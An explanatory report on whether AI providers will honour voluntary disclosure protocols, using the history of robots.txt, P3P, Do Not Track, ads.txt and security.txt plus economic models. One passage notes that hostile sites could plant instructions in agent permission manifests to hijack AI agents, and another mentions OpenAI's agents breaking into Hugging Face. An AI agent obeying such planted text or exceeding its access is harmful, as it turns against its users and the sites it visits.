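# Will AI providers honour voluntary machine-readable disclosure protocols? The evidence from web history

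## What a voluntary disclosure protocol is and what honouring one means

A disclosure protocol is a published format for stating a fact or a wish so that software can read it. The sender publishes the signal, and the receiver is the party that ought to act on it. The protocol is voluntary when no law or contract obliges the sender to publish or the receiver to act. Websites have used such formats since the 1990s. For instance, site owners list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and companies post a contact address for security researchers. Several groups now want AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or offer them to others, to adopt similar formats so that outsiders can learn how a system behaves, keep their work out of its training data, or report a fault to someone who can fix it.

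Thirty years of web history can help us judge whether AI providers will honour voluntary disclosure protocols. But earlier formats did different jobs, and people often mean different things when they call a standard a success or a failure, so we need to start with how the formats work.

### A robots.txt file, line by line

The best-known example is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner places at the top level of the site for crawlers to read. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or a training set. Here is a complete file:

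```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names the crawler that the next rule applies to, here OpenAI's GPTBot. The second line gives the start of the addresses that the owner asks GPTBot not to visit. Every address on a site begins with a slash, so a lone slash covers the whole site. The asterisk in the third line stands for every crawler the file does not name. In the last line, the owner asks those crawlers to stay out of the drafts folder but leaves them free to fetch everything else.

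Suppose a search engine's crawler is about to fetch the page /drafts/plan.html. It downloads robots.txt, doesn't find its own name, and follows the rules under the asterisk. Those rules exclude addresses that begin with /drafts/, so it skips the page. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the current specification, covers the less obvious cases. If the owner adds a line allowing /drafts/public/, that rule wins because it is longer and more specific. A crawler with its own rules ignores those under the asterisk, which can surprise owners. If line two had covered only a folder of photographs, GPTBot could have read the drafts. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything, but if a server fault prevents the file from being delivered, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

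Only the crawler applies these rules. The server will still send /drafts/plan.html to any program that requests it, and robots.txt reveals where the drafts are. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The MUSTs in their text define how a conforming crawler behaves but set no penalty for crawlers that don't conform.

According to Illyes, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the idea for the protocol came from Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer whose own site was struggling under the load from crawlers. In 1993 and 1994 robots also swamped other servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly and triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting. In *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, a short message posted on 3 July, Koster (1994) announced the agreed remedy and reported that most robots then operating either used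 it already or had promised support. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), the agreement itself, records a consensus among most robot authors and states that the standard "is not enforced by anybody".

Early on, the convention was easy for robot operators to support, because they had helped write the rules and keeping a robot out of an endless directory saved them time too. It then went more than twenty years without official status. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards as numbered documents, codified it as RFC 9309. Koster is one of the four authors, and the other three work at Google.

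### Four later formats

With the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a website sends its visitors' browsers a coded privacy policy. W3C (2002), the consortium that develops web standards, described this policy as the answers to a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Each browser compares the answers with the preferences its user has set, and the website's part is to answer truthfully.

In Do Not Track, the browser is the sender, and the websites and advertising firms it contacts are the receivers. When a user turns the setting on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to its page requests, which signals the user's request not to be tracked from one site to another.

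A website's owner publishes an ads.txt file to list the companies that may sell the site's advertising space. The automated systems that trade advertising read the file, and the owner wants buyers to check it before paying anyone who claims to be selling space on the site.

An organisation uses security.txt to ask outside researchers to report security flaws to a given address. The researchers are the receivers.

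### Wishes from outsiders and statements by companies

Do Not Track and robots.txt let an outsider state a wish that a company should obey. P3P, ads.txt and security.txt let a company or site owner publish a statement about itself or open a channel for reports.

Do Not Track is a browser setting that tells websites whether a user accepts tracking. The browser sends 1 if the user prefers no tracking, 0 if the user allows it, and nothing if the user has not chosen. In the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, Fielding and Singer (2019) require browsers to send a value only when it reflects a deliberate choice. They acknowledge that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply", and they leave it to other documents to define compliance. The specification also includes a response header in which a website can state how it treats the request,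 so it covers both users' preferences and companies' statements about themselves. W3C closed the project in 2019 for lack of deployment.

P3P is the purest case of a company describing itself. In *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) follow an imaginary shopper, Claudia, through an online store. On the home page, her browser fetches a policy under which the store keeps only ordinary access logs, finds it acceptable and shows the page without a warning. At the checkout, a different policy covers her name, address, card and telephone number. She has told her browser to warn her about telephone numbers, so a message appears and she decides whether to go on. This relies on the store's honesty. Cranor and colleagues forbid false or misleading policies, but they acknowledge that P3P has no technical means of making sites follow the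 policies they publish.

An ads.txt statement is much easier to check. Each line gives the web domain of an advertising system, the seller's account number there, and the word DIRECT if the site's owner controls the account or RESELLER if the owner has authorised somebody else to resell the space, as in "greenadexchange.com, 12345, DIRECT". *Ads.txt Specification Version 1.0* (Richter and Levitte, 2017) is modelled on robots.txt and targets one kind of fraud, the sale of advertising space under a false label. If someone offers a buyer a slot on example.com through account 99999, the buyer's software can fetch the file from example.com, find that the account isn't listed, and treat the offer as counterfeit. If a site has no file, buyers can assume that every seller is authorised, so the site gets no protection until its owner publishes one.

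The security.txt file sits at a fixed address on an organisation's website. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich) requires two entries: a contact, such as an email address or web form, and an expiry date. It recommends setting that date less than a year ahead so that nobody relies on outdated contact details. Optional entries can point to an encryption key or the organisation's disclosure policy. The format does not cover what happens after a report arrives.

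Most of what reformers ask of AI providers resembles P3P and security.txt more than robots.txt, so robots.txt is an imperfect guide. A provider that publishes a coded account of how its model behaves is in the position of Claudia's store, and one that posts an address for reports of misuse is in the position of an organisation with a security.txt file. A site owner who suspects a crawler can check the server's log, which shows each request and the name the crawler gave. Someone who reads a provider's statement about its training data has no comparable record to check. A crawler breaches robots.txt by fetching a disallowed page, whereas a provider can fail a transparency protocol by publishing nothing or by publishing a file that is wrong.

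### Adoption, adherence and truthfulness

Three tests distinguish these failures. The first is adoption, the share of eligible parties that publish the signal or say they support it. *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer, 2024) found a valid robots.txt file on about 56% of the sites in a large crawl from late 2023, a share that had barely changed in eight years. It found "noai" or one of two similar page tags, which site owners use to ask AI developers not to train on a page, on 82 of roughly 1.4 million hosts. Both figures measure adoption by site owners. The share of crawler operators that say they support robots.txt is a separate figure and could be much higher or lower.

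Adherence is the share of cases in which the receiver does what the sender asked. Dinzinger and colleagues write that the major search engines generally respect robots.txt, but experiments are needed to find out how other crawlers behave. Adherence can be measured only if the request is precise enough for violations to be identified. "Do not fetch this address" is precise enough, but "Do not track me" was too vague as long as the parties disagreed about what tracking was. The result also depends on whether one counts crawlers or requests, since one disobedient crawler among twenty may account for most of the traffic.

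A published file is truthful if it matches its publisher's conduct. This test applies mainly to companies' statements about themselves, since a request cannot be true or false. But robots.txt also depends on companies identifying their crawlers truthfully. They choose the crawlers' names, and a rule for GPTBot does not apply to a crawler that uses another name.

A standard can do well on one test and badly on the others. Suppose 100 AI providers can each publish a file that declares the company does not train models on its customers' conversations and gives an address for reports of misuse. Ninety publish the file, so adoption is 90%. Auditors find that 36 of the 90 really do keep conversations out of training, so truthfulness is 40%. Researchers then send ten genuine reports to each address. Here the report is the signal and the provider is the receiver. The providers act on 180 of the 900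 reports, so adherence is 20%.

Now suppose only ten providers publish a stricter format. Nine of the ten declarations are true, and the companies act on 85 of 100 reports, so adoption is 10%, truthfulness 90% and adherence 85%. These files are more trustworthy than those in the popular format, but the popular format has produced 36 true declarations and the strict one only nine. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants to rely on a particular company's file or to know as much as possible about the whole industry.

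### What AI providers now face

The proposals fall into four kinds. Content-use preferences are signals that publishers and artists use to state whether AI companies may use their work, for example for training. Provenance marks are data attached to a picture, recording or text that establish its origin and history, as in the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Flaw reports are structured accounts of a fault, misuse or harmful behaviour that the finder sends to someone able to act on it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *FLARE-AI*, that can send one machine-readable report to several developers and registries. Incident exchanges are schemes for sharing confidential accounts of failures and near misses, such as the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*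 (2026).

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a condition or behaviour that makes it possible to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, and an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. A researcher can therefore report a flaw before it has harmed anyone. Longpre and Appel (2025) had argued in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

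Only content-use preferences are clearly requests from outsiders, and the history of robots.txt is an imperfect guide even to them. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting of AI vendors, publishers and engineers. Participants pointed out that search engines send visitors to the sites they crawl, while AI training does not and may take visitors away. Their main complaint was that nobody could monitor compliance. A publisher states a preference when a crawler fetches the page, but a trained model cannot exclude one publisher's text from a particular task, so a condition such as "no military uses" cannot be applied. The IETF has since started work on a common vocabulary for preferences. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) reports that its working group aims to make preferences clear and machine-readable and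 leaves enforcement to lawmakers.

A protocol described as voluntary may still have legal force. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, rightsholders can withdraw permission for text and data mining through a machine-readable notice, so a company that ignores such a notice in Europe may be breaking the law. Incident reporting is also becoming mandatory, but unevenly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that a number of jurisdictions already require reports, with important gaps. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California officials judged that the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately,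 and that within days three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices. For now, voluntary protocols matter most for the events that these rules don't cover.

The evidence on how such protocols fare is of several kinds, which bear on different tests. Theory gives the conditions under which a company gains by following a standard that nobody enforces. The histories of P3P, Do Not Track and its successor, Global Privacy Control, show what happened over many years, though a history rarely isolates one cause. Controlled experiments with robots.txt measure adherence most cleanly. Traffic logs measure it at a larger scale, but there is a dispute over which requests the file covers. Scans of the web count published files and so measure adoption. The evidence closest to what AI providers are being asked to do is the newest and thinnest, and consists of surveys of channels for reporting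 flaws and audits of what the providers already disclose.

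## Theory: when a company gains by following a standard nobody enforces

Some companies will honour a protocol on principle. To predict what the others will do, economists ask whether following it pays. For a company that cares only about its own returns, it pays when

B + p × L ≥ C

Here B is the direct benefit of following the protocol, p is the probability that somebody catches the company not following it, L is what the company loses if caught, and C is the cost of compliance. No authority has to impose the loss, because customers can leave, journalists can write about the breach, and business partners can refuse to work with the company.

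### A reporting endpoint in invented numbers

An imaginary AI provider, Alder, is deciding whether to publish a reporting endpoint (an address where outsiders and their software can send flaw reports) and answer what arrives. All figures are invented and cover one year. Staff and software would cost $600,000. Early warning of flaws, plus some goodwill, would be worth $250,000. Without the channel, there is a 10% chance that a flaw somebody tried to report becomes a public scandal and loses Alder $2 million in contracts, an expected loss of $200,000. Counting that avoided loss, the channel would be worth $450,000, which is $150,000 less than it costs, so Alder doesn't run it.

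The table gives the value that each term would have to reach to change Alder's mind if the other three stayed where they are.

| Term | Starting value | Value at which Alder complies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit (B) | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 10% | 17.5% |
| Loss when caught (L) | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Cost of compliance (C) | $600,000 | $450,000 |

The expected loss from ignoring the standard is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so raising either one does little while the other is tiny. If the chance were 1%, doubling the loss from $2 million to $4 million would add only $20,000 to the expected gain from complying, compared with $1 million if the chance were 50%. Threatening Alder with a worse scandal therefore does little good when hardly anyone would find out. Outsiders can also lower the cost of complying, for example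 by giving providers free software that sorts reports and removes duplicates.

Alder could also publish the address and ignore the reports. Suppose publishing the address costs $10,000 and earns $50,000 of the goodwill, which makes it profitable on its own. Answering the reports costs the other $590,000 but brings only $400,000 in benefits, half from useful warnings and half from avoided losses. With this third option, the chance of being caught has to reach 19.5%, not 17.5%, before Alder starts answering. A protocol whose visible part is cheap and whose useful part is expensive should therefore be widely adopted but poorly followed.

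### When the rival does not comply

Alder now has one competitor, Birch, and each must decide whether to honour publishers' requests to keep their text out of training data. If both honour the requests, publishers leave their sites open and each provider earns $4 million. If both ignore them, publishers move their text behind logins and each provider earns $2 million. If only one ignores them, it trains the better model and earns $5 million, while the other loses its customers and earns nothing. The second column of payoffs shows earnings after subtracting an expected penalty (p × L) of $1.5 million from any provider that ignores the requests. These figures are also invented.

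| Alder / Birch | No penalty: Alder, Birch ($ million) | Expected penalty of 1.5: Alder, Birch ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honour | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Alder honours, Birch ignores | 0, 5 | 0, 3.5 |
| Alder ignores, Birch honours | 5, 0 | 3.5, 0 |
| Both ignore | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without a penalty, Alder earns more by ignoring the requests whatever Birch does. It earns $5 million instead of $4 million if Birch honours them, and $2 million instead of nothing if Birch doesn't. Birch reasons the same way, so both ignore the requests and earn $2 million each, when they could have earned $4 million each by honouring them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Complying costs Alder $1 million if Birch also complies and $2 million if it doesn't, which is why a company may call a standard reasonable and still refuse to be the first to follow it.

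With the penalty, Alder does best by copying Birch. If Birch honours the requests, Alder earns 4 by honouring them and 3.5 by ignoring them. If Birch ignores them, Alder earns 0.5 by ignoring them too and nothing by honouring them. This coordination problem arises for any expected penalty between $1 million and $2 million. Below that range the prisoner's dilemma remains, and above it each provider honours the requests whatever the other does.

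A joint pledge or a common start date can solve a coordination problem, because each company wants to keep its word if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge alone doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, but the threat of retaliation can if the companies face the same choice every year. Suppose Birch would permanently stop honouring requests as soon as Alder cheated, so that cheating would gain Alder $1 million once and cost it $2 million in every later year. Alder would then cheat only if it valued a dollar next year at less than a third of a dollar this year. This threat works only if Birch can detect the cheating, which is difficult because training happens inside Alder.

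Publishers can also retaliate, but an AI developer that already has their text has less to fear than a search engine does. Apart from the visitors that search engines send and AI training doesn't, the two differ in how much they depend on fresh copies. *Considerations for AI Opt-Out* (Nottingham, 2024) points out that a search engine needs a current copy of the web, while text that has gone into a model adds value for as long as the model is in use. If a site blocks a search crawler that disobeys it, the search engine's results will suffer. The developer can keep using the text it has, although it will want new text later.

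### What makes a protocol spread

Engineers have reached similar conclusions. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that looks after the internet's overall technical design, published a review of past successes and failures called *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008). It found that two factors mattered most at the start. A protocol has to meet a real need, so that its benefits exceed its costs, and early adopters have to gain something even if the rest of the internet ignores it. Thaler and Aboba thought it best if every organisation that has to change something gains much more than the change costs it. Technical quality made little difference. WEP, an early security system for wireless networks, had serious flaws but still spread widely, because there was no alternative and anyone could switch it on for their own network.

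Two of their cases are at opposite extremes. Network address translation lets several devices share one internet address. The person who installs it pays for it and benefits from it, and nobody else has to agree. Multicast between networks, which failed to meet its goals, was meant to send one stream to many receivers without a separate copy for each. It needed support from every router on the path, and network operators had to do much of the work while applications gained most. Some operators also charged by bandwidth, which multicast saves, so it could reduce their revenue.

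A reporting endpoint resembles address translation, since a provider that opens one learns about its own flaws even if no other provider does the same. Requests to stay out of training data look more like multicast, because honouring them burdens the AI company and benefits the publisher. An incident exchange falls between the two. Its first members contribute reports but get few back, and Thaler and Aboba warn that early adopters of such a protocol lose out if others don't follow. They mention government incentives as one way through this coordination problem. They also suggest waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure, so most of the AI proposals are too young to judge on deployment alone.

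Their account explains why parties adopt a protocol much better than it explains whether they use it honestly. They count a protocol as successful when it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and they chose their cases to illustrate the factors. A router that doesn't support multicast fails to pass the stream on, but a company can publish a false statement about itself in the correct format.

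### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

A more hopeful theory applies to protocols in which a company describes itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, even a seller with no competitors does best by telling the whole truth.

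The same logic applies to each provider in a market, starting with the best. Suppose four AI providers answer 90%, 60%, 30% and none of the flaw reports they receive, and none of them publishes its figure. Customers assume each provider answers the average, 45%. The best provider publishes its 90%, and the average among the silent ones falls to 30%. The provider at 60% now has a reason to publish, which cuts the average to 15%, so the provider at 30% publishes as well. Without any regulator requiring it, every provider but the worst has disclosed its figure, and customers can infer that the silent one answers no reports.

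Grossman's result depends on buyers being able to check a seller's statements afterwards at no cost. He contrasts a diamond's weight, which a seller can guarantee in writing, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data but can't falsify them. He also made explicit that communication must cost little and that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding data.

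Both conditions are weak for AI. Suppose seven in ten customers in the example never notice a missing figure and go on assuming 45%. Even if the other three assume zero, a silent provider gets an average rating of 31.5%, so the provider at 30% does better by not disclosing. Experiments suggest that people do make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants in a simple game decided whether to reveal private information to others. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, so withholding was not a mistake on their part. A laboratory game is very different from a company choosing an AI supplier, and professional buyers may be warier.

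A disclosure protocol can help with the first condition. When every provider is supposed to put the same file at the same address, a short program can list those that haven't. The protocol doesn't help with the second, because software can read a claim about training data but can't check it. If false claims go unpunished, the worst provider publishes "90%" too, and customers can no longer learn anything from the figure.

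### The chemical industry's experiment

In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of promises that nobody checked. The public had blamed the whole industry after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the association had to sign up to codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no emission levels. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

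Such a programme runs two risks. The worst performers may join because they have the most to gain from a respectable badge (adverse selection), and companies may relax after joining because the badge deflects scrutiny (moral hazard). King and Lenox could test for both in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) because American plants have to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry that year.

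They found that members were bigger and better known than non-members. Members also polluted more than similar companies, as adverse selection would predict. After the programme began, members cut their emissions relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members.

The case for moral hazard is weaker than this suggests. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, and they advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. But that method estimates the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The evidence more firmly supports the view that joining brought no faster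 improvement.

Later work, which used more years of data and corrected for which companies chose to join, found worse results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, in an industry where pollution was falling by about 4% a year. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 with a different statistical method. The inequality may explain why the same programme could reduce accidents while raising pollution. An accident stops production, injures staff and makes the news, so the company gains by preventing it, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

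From 2005 the association made its members pay for outside audits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, compared plants from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant extra fall in members' emissions. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, regardless of how much its plants emitted. King was somewhat more positive in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing later research that members had become more likely to run environmental systems that reduce toxic waste. Both findings are plausible if audits mostly improve what the auditor checks.

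King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which other research had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. Responsible Care looked like a success on paper until they compared it with public emissions data. Outsiders would find AI providers harder to check, because there is no comparable public data for much of what providers might declare.

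### The hopeful case: agents that would comply if asked clearly

All of this assumes that companies know what a protocol requires and decide whether to follow it. Sometimes nobody has told them what is expected. For example, AI agents (programs that click, fill in forms and buy things for a user) visit sites that have no standard way to state what an agent may do there, so many owners block anything that looks automated.

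In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a website can set rules for AI agents. Some rules apply to parts of a page, such as letting agents press the "Post" button at most ten times an hour or requiring a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link. Others are instructions in ordinary English, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. Marro and colleagues suspect that "many agents would be compliant if given the opportunity", as the major search crawlers are with robots.txt.

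They argue that a site that publishes the manifest can stop blocking all agents and block only those that break its rules. Developers would then follow the rules to avoid being blocked. This would take little work, because a shared library can check each click against the manifest before the browser makes it. Once popular agent software includes this check by default, a developer has to deliberately switch it off. In the inequality, the manifest lowers C to almost nothing, and B is access to the site.

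Compliance improves an agent's access only if sites treat compliant agents better than non-compliant ones, and the manifest gives sites no way to distinguish them. Marro and colleagues leave detection to other tools. If a site blocks all agents or admits them all, complying makes no difference to access. Adoption also faces a coordination problem at the start, since developers have little reason to read a file that few sites publish, and sites have little reason to write one that few agents read.

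The rules written in English are a weaker part of the scheme. A hostile site could use them to plant instructions that hijack an agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the rules as untrusted text. An agent therefore needs some freedom to disregard a site's rules, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it ignored a rule as a precaution or simply failed to comply.

So far the evidence for the hopeful case is an analogy with search engines and two working prototypes, a library for agents and a tool that writes manifests. The prototypes show that compliance is feasible and takes little effort, but not how many developers would comply against their own interest. Marro and colleagues expect manifests to suit shops, booking services and document archives, which want agents to visit, much better than sites that depend on advertising. They concede that manifests cannot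 align incentives on their own, and cite scrapers that ignore robots.txt because they want as much data as possible. A clear format should therefore help most where confusion prevents compliance, and least where the receiver wants exactly what the sender is refusing.

### Four predictions

The theory gives four predictions that the evidence from the web can test.

1. Adherence rises with the receiver's own benefit. Search crawlers should obey robots.txt more often than crawlers that collect training data, and AI providers should deal with reports of flaws in their own products more readily than with requests to give up data.
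2. Adherence rises when outsiders can see violations. A request not to fetch an address should do better than a request about what happens to the data afterwards, because only the first leaves a trace in the sender's own logs. There is a complication, since a crawler that expects to be caught can change its name, and logs may then flatter the honest crawlers' industry.
3. Adherence rises when a gatekeeper stands between the company and its money. Buyers of advertising can refuse any seller that an ads.txt file doesn't list, which turns a small chance of embarrassment into a near-certain loss of sales. But a gatekeeper that checks only whether a file exists will get files, and they may not be true.
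4. Adherence rises with legal force, provided that someone can detect a breach. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control make a good comparison, because they are similar browser signals with different legal backing. A fine raises L, and a regulator with the power to inspect raises p as well. A law about training that gives nobody a view inside the company should change much less.

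## Case histories: P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser makers have joined three attempts to protect privacy with machine-readable signals. Under P3P, companies described their own conduct and a browser acted on the descriptions. With Do Not Track, users sent a request that companies could ignore. Global Privacy Control sends nearly the same request, but companies in California and several other states must obey it.

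### P3P and the browser that blocked cookies

W3C published P3P in 2002, as part of an industry effort at self-regulation. The specification let a site send a shorthand version of its policy, called a compact policy, with a cookie. The compact policy summarised what the site did with the cookie's data in codes of three or four characters, such as TEL for telemarketing and IND for data kept indefinitely. A site that used the shorthand had to do so in good faith and publish a full policy as well.

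Few companies adopted P3P at first. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), a Carnegie Mellon University study, cites a 2003 survey that found it on about a tenth of 5,739 sites. Microsoft gave the rest a reason to adopt it by restricting third-party cookies in Internet Explorer. These are cookies set by a domain other than the site the reader chose to visit, such as an advertising network that wants to recognise the reader on other sites. From version 6 onwards, the browser by default rejected third-party cookies that came without a compact policy, or whose policy disclosed the collection of identifiable data without giving people a choice. If a site's own cookie had a policy disclosing such collection, the browser kept it only until the user closed the browser.

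Most people used Internet Explorer at the time and hardly any of them changed the default, so most browsers blocked cookies from companies without the right codes. But Internet Explorer checked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions, so a company could get its cookies accepted with a string of nonsense as easily as with an honest policy.

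In August 2010 Leon and colleagues checked 55,636 web addresses for compact P3P policies and found 33,139. Most of the addresses came from the records of a search engine that had been collecting P3P policies since 2005. The rest belonged to the 100 most visited sites, holders of a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. Because the researchers chose sites likely to have a policy, their sample can be used to estimate how accurate the policies were, but not how widely P3P was adopted.

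Their software searched for invalid codes, missing categories and contradictions, such as a policy stating both that the site kept no data and that it kept data indefinitely. It found errors in 11,176 policies, about 34% of those checked. The share falls to 24% if identical policies on the same domain are counted once, because a few hosting companies had repeated the same faulty policy across hundreds of sites. Among the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those contained errors. Amazon's consisted of a single invented code, AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009, and by 2010 it consisted of two codes that described only how Facebook would settle disputes. Internet Explorer accepted both companies' cookies.

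Many of the errors were workarounds rather than slips. Microsoft's support pages recommended an invalid three-code string to fix a technical problem with embedded pages, and Leon and colleagues found that string 2,756 times. A post on the O'Reilly technology blog offered a longer string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and 4,360 of the sites used it. That string was correctly formed, so it doesn't count towards the 34%. The researchers examined 30 of the sites that used it and could find no written privacy policy at 15. None of the policies they did find properly matched the codes. Adding the blog's string to the faulty ones makes 47% of the sample suspect.

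TRUSTe certification made no difference to the error rate. Of the 391 certified sites with a compact policy, 134 had errors, which is also 34%. The advertising networks did better, with one error in 11 policies, perhaps because their business depended on third-party cookies and they took more care over the codes. But 11 policies is a very small sample, and a correctly written policy can still be false.

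In terms of the earlier inequality, a compact policy brought a site a large benefit for the effort of copying one line from a blog. An honest policy took much more work and brought no extra benefit. The penalty for lying was zero in practice, although not in law. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had acted against companies over false written privacy policies, but by 2010 it had brought no case over a false machine-readable one.

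Leon and colleagues thought companies would have corrected their errors if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty policies, though they expected that harder-to-detect mistakes might then become more common. Microsoft dropped P3P from its browsers with Windows 10 in 2015. An AI provider would face similar incentives if its customers' purchasing software required a machine-readable safety statement but checked only that the file existed.

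### Do Not Track, from prototype to closure

The idea behind Do Not Track dates from 2007, when the FTC received a request for a list of tracking companies that browsers could block, similar to the register of people who don't want calls from telemarketers. Nothing came of it. In July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that sent two requests with every page visit, one not to tailor advertising and one not to track. They needed both because many advertising firms' existing opt-outs stopped tailored adverts but not data collection. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) describes how the first request dropped out and the second became the one-line signal "DNT: 1".

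The FTC's staff endorsed Do Not Track in a December 2010 report. Firefox began to support the signal in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April, and Chrome in November 2012. Soghoian warned in 2011 that adding the signal to browsers was the easy part. Stamm had written the first version in a few minutes, but no advertising network had agreed to look for the signal.

In September 2011 W3C set up a working group of advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates to settle what the Do Not Track signal should mean. The advertising industry seemed to be accepting the idea. In February 2012, as the White House launched its plans for consumer privacy, the Digital Advertising Alliance, created by the main American advertising trade bodies, promised that its members would recognise a browser-based choice within the year.

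Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. This broke the principle that the signal should reflect the user's deliberate choice, and the advertisers' alliance said that its members need not honour a preference that a browser maker had set. Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track specification, wrote a patch for Apache, the software that then ran a large share of the world's websites, to discard the signal whenever it came from Internet Explorer 10. This also discarded the signal from people who had chosen the setting on purpose, since a server can't tell them apart from those who had left the default alone. Microsoft reversed its decision in April 2015.

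Meanwhile the working group had split its work into two documents. One defined how a browser sends the signal and was largely complete by 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The other, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), was to define what a company must do when it receives the signal. Four of its five listed editors had left by the end of 2014.

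The parties disagreed about what counted as tracking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defined it as keeping information that could link a person's actions or reading habits across places or over time, with exceptions for the site the person was visiting and for firms that measure its traffic. Many industry opt-outs only stopped firms from tailoring adverts. On the industry's understanding, an advertising network that stopped tailoring adverts would have complied with a request not to be tracked even if it kept its record of the person's browsing, which the foundation counted as tracking.

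The advertisers' alliance left the Do Not Track group in September 2013, after Peter Swire, one of the group's chairs, had already gone. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", while Swire and others doubted that the effort would succeed. The group then polled its members on whether to continue. According to Consumer Watchdog, a Microsoft lawyer was among those in favour, and the chairs wanted to finish a basic tool first and return to the harder questions later. The group continued for five more years before closing on 17 January 2019. In her closing notice for W3C, Jia (2019) explained that "adoption has not proceeded".

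By then many people were sending the signal. DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, found in November 2018 that about 23% of American adults had turned the setting on. But Hoyt could list only four well-known sites that had honoured it: Twitter, Pinterest, Reddit and Medium. *The End of Do Not Track*, written while the talks were breaking down, noted that Twitter and Pinterest had to decide for themselves which tracking to stop. Twitter withdrew in May 2017, saying that no industry-wide approach had emerged, and Reddit later stopped too. Of the four, only Medium and Pinterest still acted on the signal in July 2020.

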